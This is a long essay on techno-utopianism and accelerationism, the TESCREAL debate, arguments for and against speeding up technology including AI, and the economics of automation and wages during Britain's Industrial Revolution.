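# Techno-utopianism and the case against assuming that technological progress benefits humanity

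## What techno-utopianism is and where it came from

Techno-utopianism is the view that technological progress can bring a near-ideal society and should therefore be sped up. People who hold it have disagreed about whether that society would be socialist or capitalist, and whether human beings in their present form would live in it. They all expect science and engineering to remove the main causes of misery, which always include scarcity and sometimes ageing and death. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, held an unusually pure form of the view as a teenager in the 1990s. He wanted people to build a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human mind, as soon as possible because he expected it to end hunger, disease and death. *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith* (Shullenberger, 2026) quotes an early text in which he called this pursuit "the Interim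 Meaning of Life".

Techno-optimism is a weaker claim than techno-utopianism. In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher defines it as the stance that technology plays a key role in making good prevail over bad. His example is Jeff Bezos, who said of climate change in 2019, when he was head of Amazon, that "you can invent your way out of any box". Bezos was confident that people would solve a particular problem, but he did not promise an ideal society or say how fast technology in general should advance. The philosopher Peter Königs rejects Danaher's definition, which requires techno-optimists to believe that technology makes the world good, not just better.

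Accelerationism here means the position that technology, above all AI, should advance as fast as possible. (Political theorists earlier used the word for the idea of pushing capitalism to its limits in order to transform it.) Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts under the name Beff Jezos, is the usual example. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres writes that Verdon wants superintelligence soon whether or not it adopts human values. Accelerationists need not expect utopia, since some want speed only because they fear that a rival country will develop the technology first.

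The default assumption is that a new technology benefits humanity unless someone shows otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on critics, though laws can shift it to the technology's makers. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let tens of thousands of chemicals already in use stay on the market unless the Environmental Protection Agency showed an unreasonable risk. Makers of new medicines, by contrast, must show that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it.

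### Has helped, will help, should go faster

People who argue for technology often treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. One is the historical claim that technology has helped so far, for which the evidence is strong. Ozy Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that for most of the past only half of all children lived to the age of 15, while today 96% do. Oxford University Press' *A Critical Attitude to Technology* explains that optimists can grant that particular inventions did harm, because their claim is about modern technology as a whole.

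The claim that technology will keep helping people is a forecast, and it relies on the further assumption that future technologies will resemble past ones, at least in leaving people time to notice harm and repair it. Even if technology has helped and will keep helping, it doesn't follow that faster progress is better than slower progress. Someone who expects a technology to be enormously good may still prefer to have it ten years later, if ten years of work would make it safer. The delay is worthwhile if the added safety outweighs the benefits lost in that decade. Yudkowsky now takes roughly this position on superintelligence.

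Several kinds of harm explain why a good record might not continue. A sale is evidence that the buyer and seller both expect to gain, but not that anyone else does. In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit to people who took no part in the decision. Factory smoke is the standard example of a cost, and vaccination provides a benefit when it stops a person from infecting the neighbours.

Dual-use research produces results that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In 1909, Fritz Haber demonstrated a method of making ammonia from the nitrogen in air. It kept Germany supplied with explosives during the First World War and is now used to make the fertiliser that grows much of the world's food. A researcher's or funder's good intentions do not determine how other people will use the result.

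An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value of its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) defined it similarly, as the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent, drastic loss of its potential. A worldwide dictatorship that could never fall would count, even if it killed nobody. Humanity's long record of recovering from disasters is weak evidence about such events, because a society that had failed to recover would not exist to examine that record.

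### From Francis Bacon to effective accelerationism

In the 1620s, the English philosopher and statesman Francis Bacon turned the idea of improving human life through science into a programme. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* describes the aim as mastering nature through observation and experiment to improve living conditions. In *New Atlantis*, a story published after his death, Bacon imagined an island whose research college worked towards "the effecting of all things possible". He contributed the idea of research as an organised public undertaking.

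The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, extended the hope to human nature. He wrote a sketch of the progress of the human mind in 1793 and 1794, while hiding from the revolutionary government. In it he argued that knowledge, equality and morals would advance together. He saw no limit to the process and expected the human lifespan to lengthen indefinitely. Much of the later dispute is about his premise that scientific and moral progress go together.

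By the late nineteenth century, writers were describing societies perfected by technology. The historian Howard Segal, in *Technological Utopianism in American Culture* (1985), studied 25 Americans who published such visions between 1883 and 1933. Most are now forgotten, but Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888) inspired hundreds of socialist clubs. Segal found that these writers saw utopia as a probable extension of existing trends and expected technicians to run it. People with different politics shared this hope. Marx and Engels wanted workers, once in power, to increase productive forces "as rapidly as possible", and the Soviet state adopted the same goal.

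Techno-utopianism revived in the United States in the 1990s. In a 1995 essay, the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron named this version the "Californian Ideology." They wrote that it combined the 1960s counterculture's distrust of authority with free-market economics, and that the two were united by the belief that computer networks would free individuals from governments and old hierarchies. They also objected that its adherents had forgotten how much public money had gone into computing and the internet.

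In the same state and years, a smaller group focused on biology. Max More, a British philosopher, had founded Extropianism in the late 1980s, and Timelines' *Timeline of transhumanism* summarises its aim as overcoming every limit, particularly mortality. It was the first organised form of modern transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to re-engineer themselves, perhaps to the point of creating new, "posthuman" species. More felt so indebted to Bacon that he proposed a calendar starting from the publication of Bacon's *Novum Organum*, according to Critical Posthumanism. The sociologist James Hughes wrote in *The Politics of Transhumanism* that their combination of radical technological optimism and libertarian politics set the Extropians apart. Other transhumanists, including Hughes, wanted the same technologies under democratic control.

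Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, appeared online in 2022, with Verdon as its best-known founder. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good and that had come to focus heavily on the dangers of AI. The founders of e/acc argued from thermodynamics that the universe favours systems that capture and use more energy, so people should join the growth of intelligence and energy use rather than resist it. The investor Marc Andreessen brought a similar message to a much larger audience with a manifesto in 2023. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responded with an essay in favour of speeding up protective technologies first.

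### The doubters

Jean-Jacques Rousseau attacked the link between science and morals more than forty years before Condorcet relied on it. In 1750 he won a prize from the Academy of Dijon for an essay on whether the revival of the sciences and arts had improved morals. He answered that the revival had made morals worse by encouraging luxury and vanity.

The Luddites had a more practical complaint. The Nottinghamshire knitters who began breaking stocking frames in 1811 worked in a trade that had used them for two centuries, though "Luddite" now means someone who dislikes machines. They demanded better piece rates, wages in money rather than goods, and an end to the hiring of untrained workers and to the cheap, badly made stockings that were driving down prices. They often smashed the frames of employers who refused and spared the rest. The cloth finishers of Yorkshire did oppose particular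 machines, including the gig mill, which raised the nap on cloth. They had an old statute on their side until Parliament repealed it in 1809. Both groups were disputing the terms on which employers introduced machines and who would bear the losses. Parliament responded in 1812 by making frame-breaking punishable by death.

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, doubted that anyone could set such terms. In *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954, he used the word "technique" for the search for the most efficient method in every activity, including office work and propaganda as well as manufacturing. Once a more efficient method exists, he argued, competition forces people to adopt it, and their choices matter less and less. If Ellul is right, plans to steer technology are nearly as naive as utopianism. The counter-examples are societies that restricted a profitable or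 powerful technology and made the restriction last.

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in April 2000 in *Wired*, the magazine that had done most to spread the Californian Ideology. He worried that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves and spread, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. He added that these technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, need no rare materials or large installations, so knowledge alone might let a small group cause mass destruction. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning giving up some lines of research altogether.

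### The transhumanist origins of the warnings about AI

Joy traced his alarm to a conversation with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who looked forward to merging with machines. Many of the first people to warn at length of an AI catastrophe started out as optimists like Kurzweil. They had hoped for superintelligence, which led them to take it seriously and then to fear it.

Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) brought the term "existential risk" into wide use. In it, Bostrom wrote that technologies such as machine intelligence present "unprecedented opportunities and risks". He wrote in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* that *Existential Risks* grew out of a talk at a gathering held by Foresight, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology.

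Yudkowsky took part in the Extropian movement and in 2000 helped to found the Singularity Institute, originally to build a superintelligence quickly. Within a few years he concluded that a machine without the right goals would destroy humanity, and he turned the institute towards that problem. He now wants all projects to build superintelligence shut down. He still hopes that humanity will achieve perfect health and immortality, as Farrell (2026) notes in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, a review of a critical book by the astrophysicist Adam Becker.

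People in these circles also helped start the companies they came to fear. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel set up a conference series, the Singularity Summit, through which the AI company DeepMind found early funding from Thiel, according to Torres. Jaan Tallinn, another early investor in DeepMind, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Concern about AI has also come from outside these circles. The mathematicians Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good raised it in the 1960s, before the transhumanist movement existed, and some of the best-known recent warnings have come from mainstream researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

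### The TESCREAL thesis and its critics

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue from this history that the people racing to build superintelligence and the people warning against it belong to one movement. They call it TESCREAL, after the initials of seven outlooks. Three of these, transhumanism, Extropianism and effective altruism, were mentioned earlier. Singularitarianism is the expectation that superhuman intelligence will soon transform history. Modern Cosmists look forward to humans merging with technology and spreading through space. Rationalism is the community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning, and longtermism is the belief that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

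The two published the full argument in 2024. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, summarises their claims that the values behind much of the drive for artificial general intelligence (AGI) come from Anglo-American eugenics, that eugenic attitudes survive in the movement, and that talk of "safety" helps AI developers avoid accountability. The paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, adds an argument that does not depend on the link to eugenics. It argues that engineers have nothing definite to test a system against unless it is built for a specific use.

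Torres bases the claim that there is one movement partly on overlapping membership and partly on a shared goal. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (June 2023) describes a common vision of abundance, immortality and a civilisation of trillions among the stars, with "doomers" and "accelerationists" at two ends of it. Torres's later *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* compares Yudkowsky with Verdon. Both want superintelligence and want it to colonise space, but Yudkowsky wants to wait until its makers can give it human values. Torres attributes the hostility between the camps to the "narcissism of small differences". In May 2026, a month after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Torres was still calling it a family quarrel, as RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reported.

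Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders find strange, such as that AI will largely determine humanity's future and that minds descended from ours should spread to other stars. But Brennan compares these to the assumptions about elections and free speech that Republicans and Democrats share, which form the background to their arguments without making them one party. Brennan adds that plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and that Torres tends to treat anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all.

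Torres replies that they have never claimed that all these people think alike, but Torres's definition of a "TESCREAList" has changed. In the Truthdig article, it was anyone linked to more than one of the seven outlooks. In the later essay, a TESCREAList must want to create posthuman beings, which excludes some effective altruists. The narrower definition is easier to defend, but it fits poorly with Torres's claim that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. One reader of *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* guessed that the true figure among employees of technology companies was below 20%, but neither Torres nor the reader offered survey data.

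The charge of eugenics has some basis. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed among existential risks the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children, though he noted that measured intelligence had been rising. Hughes and a co-author, Eli Sennesh, answer that each of the seven philosophies also has a progressive wing, which the TESCREAL account leaves out. The origins of a belief also do not show whether it is true, so Huxley's views on heredity have no bearing on whether superintelligence is dangerous.

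The thesis holds up fairly well as intellectual history and explains why both camps talk so readily about galaxies, but it is much less useful for deciding what to do. If a government asked Yudkowsky and Verdon whether to permit the next large AI system, they would give opposite answers, and that difference is significant for anyone alive now. Torres also calls both men "pro-extinctionist", an odd label for Yudkowsky, a campaigner whose main argument is that superintelligence would kill everyone on Earth.

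Rejecting both camps still leaves open the question of how fast technology should advance. Torres has written that humanity should "slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan replies that a halt would have stopped the recent improvement in solar power, and would leave poor households without clean cookstoves, because nobody has yet designed one good enough for them to want.

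## The argument that faster progress is good by default

Defenders of rapid progress rarely write their argument out in steps. In its strongest form it has five premises:

1. Past technology made human lives longer and richer.
2. Inventors keep only a small part of the gains from their inventions, so they invent less than would be best for everyone.
3. Progress builds on itself, because each discovery brings forward others that depend on it.
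4. Delay costs lives, because people go on dying of things that a new technology would have prevented.
5. When a technology does harm, people notice and correct the error before the harm outgrows the gains.

The conclusion is that people should speed technology up unless someone shows that a particular invention is an exception. This depends on the further assumption that future technologies will resemble past ones. If they do, the historical record makes any new technology a good bet. Markets supply too little invention because inventors receive only a small share of the gains, and it is better to have the missing inventions soon because gains compound and delay does harm. Losses stay small because people correct their errors.

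The argument depends most on the premise about error correction. Suppose having a technology a year earlier brings a benefit B, but hurrying adds a probability p of a permanent loss L. Hurrying is worthwhile only if B is greater than p × L. The other four premises help to show that B is large, but someone could accept all of them and still reject the conclusion. If L were a thousand times as large as B, an added risk of more than one in a thousand would make hurrying a mistake. Only the premise about error correction gives a reason to think that p is close to zero.

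### Longer lives and less poverty

The historian James Riley estimates that average life expectancy worldwide was about 29 years around 1800. The United Nations puts it at 73 for 2024. More than 40% of children died before the age of five in 1800, compared with 3.7% in 2023. The economic historian Michail Moatsos estimates that about three-quarters of the world's people could not afford basic food, heating and shelter in 1820. By the World Bank's current standard of $3 a day, about a tenth of people now live in extreme poverty, or roughly 800 million, down from 2.3 billion in 1990.

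It is harder to say how much of this was due to technology. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston compared life expectancy at the same level of national income in the 1930s and the 1960s. People lived much longer in the later period, and Preston concluded that rising incomes explained only 10% to 25% of the worldwide gain. Most of the rest came from public health measures and medical knowledge, which poor countries could adopt before they became rich. This supports the optimist's case, though the gains also depended on governments to build sewers and run vaccination campaigns.

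The gains were also uneven. British wages grew slowly for decades during the Industrial Revolution, and the recent fall in poverty may be ending. Max Roser, the founder of the website Our World in Data, projected in 2025 that the number of extremely poor people would stop falling around 2030, because most of them now live in countries whose economies have barely grown.

### What inventors keep

The best-known evidence on inventors' share is "Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy" (2004), in which the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators captured about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. They kept about 7% of the gain at first, and competitors eroded that share by about 20% a year.

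A simplified calculation shows how an initial share of 7% becomes 2.2% of an invention's total present value. If the invention yields a constant gain for ever, the innovator's share of that value is a × r/(r + d), where a is the initial share, r is the rate at which people discount future gains and d is the rate at which the innovator's share erodes. With a discount rate of 9% and an erosion rate of 20%, this is 0.07 × 0.09/0.29, or about 2.2%. A later version of the study, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005), added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction of the gains.

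Other evidence supports the view that society gains more from research than the firms that pay for it do. In "Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry" (2013), Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated that research by American companies returns about 55% to society and 21% to the firm, after allowing for the business that an innovator takes from its rivals. The economist Matt Clancy likewise estimates that spending on science returns many times its cost.

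These figures support public funding for research at least as well as they support lighter regulation. They also leave out most externalities. James Bonsack's cigarette-rolling machine, patented in 1881, made cigarettes far cheaper, and a calculation like Nordhaus's would count the savings as a gain to smokers without subtracting the harm from lung cancer.

### Andreessen's manifesto

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) uses all five premises. Andreessen argues that growth comes only from population, natural resources and technology, and that only technology can last as a source because populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited. As proof that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic", he cites Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create. He says markets correct errors because sellers who fail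 to please buyers must learn or close. He also believes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created.

Andreessen bases his premise that progress builds on itself on Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", which holds that each advance speeds up the next. The evidence for this is mixed. Bloom, Van Reenen, Charles Jones and Michael Webb found in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady rate because companies kept hiring more researchers. Andreessen blames regulators and a hostile culture for the general slowdown in productivity growth since about 1970, but by his own account, computing was the field they left alone. AI could reverse the trend by doing the work of many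 more researchers.

The most disputed passage is the claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that the resulting deaths are a form of murder. Malaria, for example, kills about 600,000 people a year, so each year of delay to a vaccine that halved the toll would lead to about 300,000 deaths. For the same reasoning to apply to every slowdown of AI, the delayed systems would have to produce cures that clinical trials and hospitals would not have held up anyway, and they would have to save more people than they killed. A rule that delayed only the systems most useful for designing pathogens might well save lives.

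Andreessen sees little danger in faster progress. In "Why AI Will Save the World", published four months before the manifesto, he dismissed as superstition the fear that AI might develop motives of its own and kill people. A reader who thinks there is even a small chance of this has to weigh that risk against the cures.

Critics also questioned whom Andreessen was arguing against. The news site 404 Media called his opponent a straw man, since hardly anyone objects to technology in the abstract. Soon after the manifesto appeared, the policy writer James Pethokoukis raised a similar point with him in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*. Andreessen agreed that the public likes technology and said that his target was the elites who make policy and run the media. In the manifesto, he does name ideas he opposes, including existential risk, sustainability,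 technology ethics and the precautionary principle. This is a problem for his argument, because people who worry about such things often find the errors that others then correct.

Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disputed Andreessen's statement that he is not a utopian. When Pethokoukis raised the same charge, Andreessen answered that he expects flawed people to reach a better world by small steps, but not a perfect one. His method may be gradual, but he also predicts in the manifesto that goods will be almost free and that the population will reach 50 billion or more. That is near enough to an ideal society to count as techno-utopianism, and Andreessen put his denial under the heading "Not Utopia, But Close Enough".

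Andreessen has not softened the argument since. In July 2024 he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, published "The Little Tech Agenda", which called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups and promised to support politicians of either party who favoured start-ups. On 1 January 2026 their investment firm reposted a podcast in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed the manifesto.

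### The step from past to future

Aviation shows how well error correction can work. In early 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first type of jet airliner in commercial service, broke up over the Mediterranean. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a water tank and changed the pressure inside it thousands of times until it split. They traced the failure to metal fatigue, and manufacturers designed later jets to withstand it. The correction worked because the harm was sudden and obvious, had a cause that engineers could find, and was small enough in scale that nearly everyone survived and could learn from it. A technology whose harms lack these features may not be corrected this way.

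Optimists can point out that even the worst disasters of the past century caused only temporary dips in the long-run trend. Global life expectancy fell by almost two years during the Covid-19 pandemic and had recovered by 2023. But a good average doesn't rule out a rare disaster large enough to cancel the gains. Suppose that industrial technology has carried a 1% risk of ending civilisation in every decade since about 1775. Civilisation would still have had a 78% chance (0.99^25) of surviving all 25 decades, so people should expect to see a clean record even if the danger is real.

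At the usual 95% confidence level, 25 decades without a catastrophe rule out only risks above about 11% per decade. If the relevant danger began with nuclear weapons in 1945, the record covers just eight decades and rules out only risks above about 31% per decade.

For extinction, even these bounds may be too optimistic, since only survivors can look back on the record. In "Anthropic Shadow" (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that people will therefore tend to underestimate the frequency of disasters that would have prevented them from existing. It is disputed how much this weakens survival as evidence of low risk. Somebody who feared nuclear war in 1945 and is still alive in 2026 seems to have some reason for reassurance, because survival was more likely if the risk was low. Near misses and smaller disasters are better evidence because they leave witnesses whether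 the risk of extinction is high or low.

An optimist can accept all of this and answer that stagnation has victims too. Andreessen takes the point from Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century French economist who contrasted the visible effects of a policy with those that nobody sees. A patient who dies because a drug arrived late never appears in the drug's safety record. Covid-19 vaccines reached the public in less than a year, when most vaccines take many, and Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* (2022) that they prevented almost 20 million deaths in their first year of use. Even a short delay would have killed a great many people. (The developers still ran large trials first.)

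Andreessen's own example is smoke from wood and other fuels burned indoors, which kills around three million people a year. Those deaths are a strong argument for economic growth in poor countries, but a weaker one for speeding up the most advanced technology, because gas and electric stoves have existed for more than a century and the affected households mostly lack the money or the power supply to use them. Brennan's better cookstove would help, but designing one doesn't require faster progress in AI or gene editing.

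Bastiat's principle also applies to caution. The American drug reviewer Frances Kelsey held up approval of the sedative thalidomide in 1960 and 1961, while it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies in other countries. The American children spared by her delay are as hard to identify as the patients who died because of other delays. A fair count must include both groups, and can favour speed for one technology and delay for another.

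### Danaher's template and the values critique

Danaher's *Techno-Optimism* breaks such arguments into four premises that can be checked one at a time. The facts premise describes how things are or will be, and the value premise defines what counts as good. The evaluation premise is that, by those values, the good prevails over the bad. The technology premise is that technology plays a key role in making the good prevail. Danaher's main example is the psychologist Steven Pinker, who in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) traces improvements in life expectancy, poverty, education and much else over the past 250 to 300 years.

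The values critique is that optimists measure the wrong things. Higher incomes and more choice are not gains to someone who thinks a simple life is better. Danaher suggests that optimists reply with "pluralistic overwhelm", showing improvement on so many values that critics will find their own on the list. This may persuade a critic who cares about child mortality, but not one who cares about something the list omits, such as the welfare of the more than 70 billion chickens slaughtered each year, most of them from industrial farms.

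Mathematicians recently had a similar dispute about their own subject. On 11 September 2026, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao (2026) published a declaration that he and 24 other Fields Medal winners had signed. Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics shortly before. The signatories accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but they wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

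The argument depends on how mathematicians used to work. Solving a famous problem usually took a new idea. Colleagues then discussed and simplified the proof for years, until students could learn it from a textbook. The number of solved problems was therefore a fair measure of progress in understanding. If a company produces proofs faster than people can absorb them, that number may rise while understanding stalls or declines. The signatories added that AI could also deepen understanding, and that the outcome will depend largely on the people who control it.

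In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Tim Gowers (2026) objected to the value premise, although he is a Fields medallist and agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. He wrote that some mathematicians work on problems in order to gain understanding, while others, including him, seek understanding mainly in order to solve problems. He did not want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong. He and the signatories can therefore disagree about how much good the same list of new theorems represents.

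Proofs and Prompts published further objections in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argued that standards of understanding have always changed, and that mathematicians already rely on theorems they do not fully understand. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agreed that understanding is the goal but found it odd to blame machines for producing output efficiently when universities have long rewarded mathematicians for output.

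The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) is optimistic in his reply, *The mathematicians rebel against AI*. He expects large benefits that nobody can yet see, and he thinks AI may learn to explain mathematics as well as prove theorems. Mathematicians could also start giving jobs and prestige to people who make sense of machine-made proofs, a practical remedy that would work only if universities adopted it. It remains unknown whether understanding is declining, since the declaration contained a warning but no measurements.

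### Treadmills, limits and Danaher's modest optimism

The treadmill critique is that people get used to improvements and soon want more, so progress never leaves them satisfied. Danaher replies that this is true mainly of subjective happiness. Parents may get used to a low rate of child mortality, but that does not make their children's survival worth less.

The sustainability critique says that growth will exhaust the resources it depends on. Optimists answer that technology can make more from less: an aluminium drinks can weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and under 13 grams by 2011. Critics respond that total use can rise even when each product needs less, and that carbon emissions have done so worldwide. The same gap weakens Andreessen's claim that American carbon emissions per person are lower than they were 100 years ago, because the population has roughly tripled since then. Danaher adds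 that an optimist need not defend growth at all, since technology could also support a stable economy that uses less. (A more distant version of the critique is that the universe will eventually run out of usable energy, to which Danaher can oppose only speculative physics.)

Danaher largely concedes another objection, that material technology is not enough on its own. A society also needs ways to generate ideas, select among them and turn them into things people can use. Markets select what is profitable, democracies what is popular, and scientists what survives testing and the judgement of their peers. None of these directly selects what is good for humanity. The premise that errors get corrected therefore holds only where institutions are good enough.

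Danaher considers the charge that optimism is irrational the most serious. Nobody can reliably predict technology decades ahead, and the political theorist Michael Keary has criticised the assumption in climate models that technology will progress smoothly, since past progress came in unpredictable bursts. Danaher replies that this uncertainty is an equally good reason to doubt confident pessimism. He also suggests that optimists could aim only to preserve what is already good, a goal that does not support accelerationism.

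Danaher ultimately defends a techno-optimism which holds only that technology may help good to prevail, and that whether it does depends partly on what people do together. He argues that people are more likely to act if they believe they can succeed, so they should cultivate that belief and then build the necessary institutions. His evidence comes from psychology, including studies in which patients with HIV or breast cancer who felt able to influence their health tended to do better. Those findings concern individuals, and a company that is confident in its product might just as easily skip a safety test. Danaher's position also doesn't settle how fast technology should advance, since someone who holds it could favour slowing a technology down until the institutions meant to control it exist.

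## Who gains when technology raises output

Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2% of the value of their inventions, and competition passes most of the rest on to buyers through lower prices. But most buyers are also workers, and a machine that makes their shirts cheaper may put them out of a job. Economists track how income is divided using the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital and land. If it stays constant, average pay rises as fast as output per worker, but if it falls, pay lags behind and may even drop while the economy grows.

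Many economists expect higher productivity to raise wages eventually. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, call this belief the "productivity bandwagon" and argue that it is true only under certain conditions.

### How automation changes wages

Daron Acemoglu had worked out the economic side of those conditions with Pascual Restrepo in papers published in 2018 and 2019, which treat production as a set of tasks. Making a shirt, for example, involves spinning yarn, weaving it, cutting the cloth, sewing it and keeping the accounts. Machines do the tasks they can do more cheaply than people, and people do the rest.

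When automation moves a task from workers to machines, those workers must compete for the remaining work, which pushes wages down and reduces labour's share of income. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect.

Automation also makes output cheaper. Customers then buy more of it or spend what they save on other things, and producers need more people for the tasks that machines cannot do. This productivity effect is large only if the machine is much cheaper than the worker. Self-checkout tills displace cashiers but save shops little, because customers still have to scan the goods. The tills therefore create little demand for other workers.

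Technology can also create tasks in which people have the advantage, such as signalling on the railways and programming computers. These new tasks raise both wages and labour's share of income. In "Automation and New Tasks" (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks offset almost all of the displacement of labour by automation in the United States between 1947 and 1987, but only about half over the next thirty years.

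Average pay equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share. Average pay therefore falls, even as output rises, whenever the labour share shrinks by a larger percentage than output per worker grows. Suppose an economy spends equal amounts on ten tasks and people do six of them, so the labour share is 60%. If a machine takes over one of the six, the share drops to 50%. If output per worker rises by 10%, average pay falls by about 8% (1.10 × 50/60 = 0.92). Output per worker would have to rise by 20% to keep pay where it was. If new tasks then brought the labour share back to 60%, average pay would be 10% higher than before the machine.

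Employers base wages on what one more worker would add to output. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that this amount normally rises with average output if firms can buy any number of machines without driving up their cost. Firms then keep adding machines until people to work alongside them are scarce. A lasting fall in average wages therefore requires machines, or something they depend on such as land or energy, to stay scarce. That is more plausible over five years than over fifty, because factories and power stations take time to build. People in a trade that machines have taken over may still lose heavily, whatever happens to the average.

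### Engels' pause

Economists discuss Britain's Industrial Revolution more than any other historical case. In *Engels' pause*, Robert Allen (2009) named its early decades after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. Allen compared the most widely used estimates of output and wages and found that between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, while real wages (adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%.

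If pay grew by a factor of 1.12 and output per worker by 1.46, both adjusted with the same price index, a labour share of 60% would have fallen to 60% × 1.12/1.46, or about 46%. Allen's own series shows a slightly smaller fall, from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, while capital's share more than doubled from about 20%.

Allen thinks the lag in wages was part of how the economy grew. New machines increased the demand for capital and raised profits, and owners invested part of those profits in more machines. Once there was enough capital to make use of the new technology, wages began to keep pace with output. Between 1840 and 1900 real wages rose by 123% and output per worker by 90%. On this account, the lag in earlier workers' wages helped fund the investment that later workers benefited from.

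### Crafts's reply and the choice of price index

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, repeated Allen's comparison with newer annual estimates of British output and its prices, which Stephen Broadberry and colleagues had published in 2015. In these estimates, output per worker grew by 38% between 1780 and 1840. Crafts calculated that even the older data should have given 39%, not 46%. He kept Allen's cost-of-living index and source for money wages, but argued that the cost of living was the wrong measure for working out how employers and workers divided the income.

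Suppose a weaver makes ten yards of cloth a day, which sell for ten shillings, and receives six, a labour share of 60%. A better loom doubles output to twenty yards, and the price of cloth halves. The day's cloth still sells for ten shillings and the weaver still receives six, so the labour share has not changed. If the price of bread has not changed either, the weaver can buy no more bread than before. The gain has gone to people who buy cloth, but anyone who compared the doubled output with how much bread the weaver can buy would wrongly conclude that the employer had taken all of it.

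British workers spent most of their wages on food and rent, while British factories made textiles that became cheaper every year. To find the labour share, Crafts therefore divided money wages by the price of what the economy produced. The table applies each set of figures to an economy that starts with a labour share of 60%.

| Figures for 1780 to 1840 | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages | Resulting labour share |
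|---|---|---|---|
| Allen, wages adjusted for the cost of living | 46% | 12% | 46% |
| Crafts, wages adjusted for the cost of living | 38% | 21% | 52% |
| Crafts, wages adjusted for the price of output | 38% | 44% | 62% |

Better data and a different cost-of-living index remove less than half of the apparent fall in the labour share, and using the price of output removes the rest. In Crafts's full series, which starts from a lower figure, the labour share fell by about five percentage points between 1770 and 1800, then rose from 55.8% in 1800 to 59.2% in 1840. Any pause was therefore short and came in the late eighteenth century.

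Profits grew from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but the share going to landowners as rent fell by almost as much, from 21.8% to 8.5%. Crafts describes this as a transfer from "vieux riche" to "nouveau riche" that left the division between rich and poor largely unchanged. Some of the gain also went abroad. Between 1801 and 1840, the price of British exports fell by 44% relative to the price of imports, so foreign customers got far more British cloth for their money.

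Allen had anticipated part of this objection by also calculating the labour share from money values, which need no price index. He found a fall from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841, but he relied on older estimates of national income. The evidence now favours Crafts on the labour share, since most other estimates are closer to his. One of them, which Allen himself published in 2019, is based on contemporary tables of incomes by social class and puts labour's share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846.

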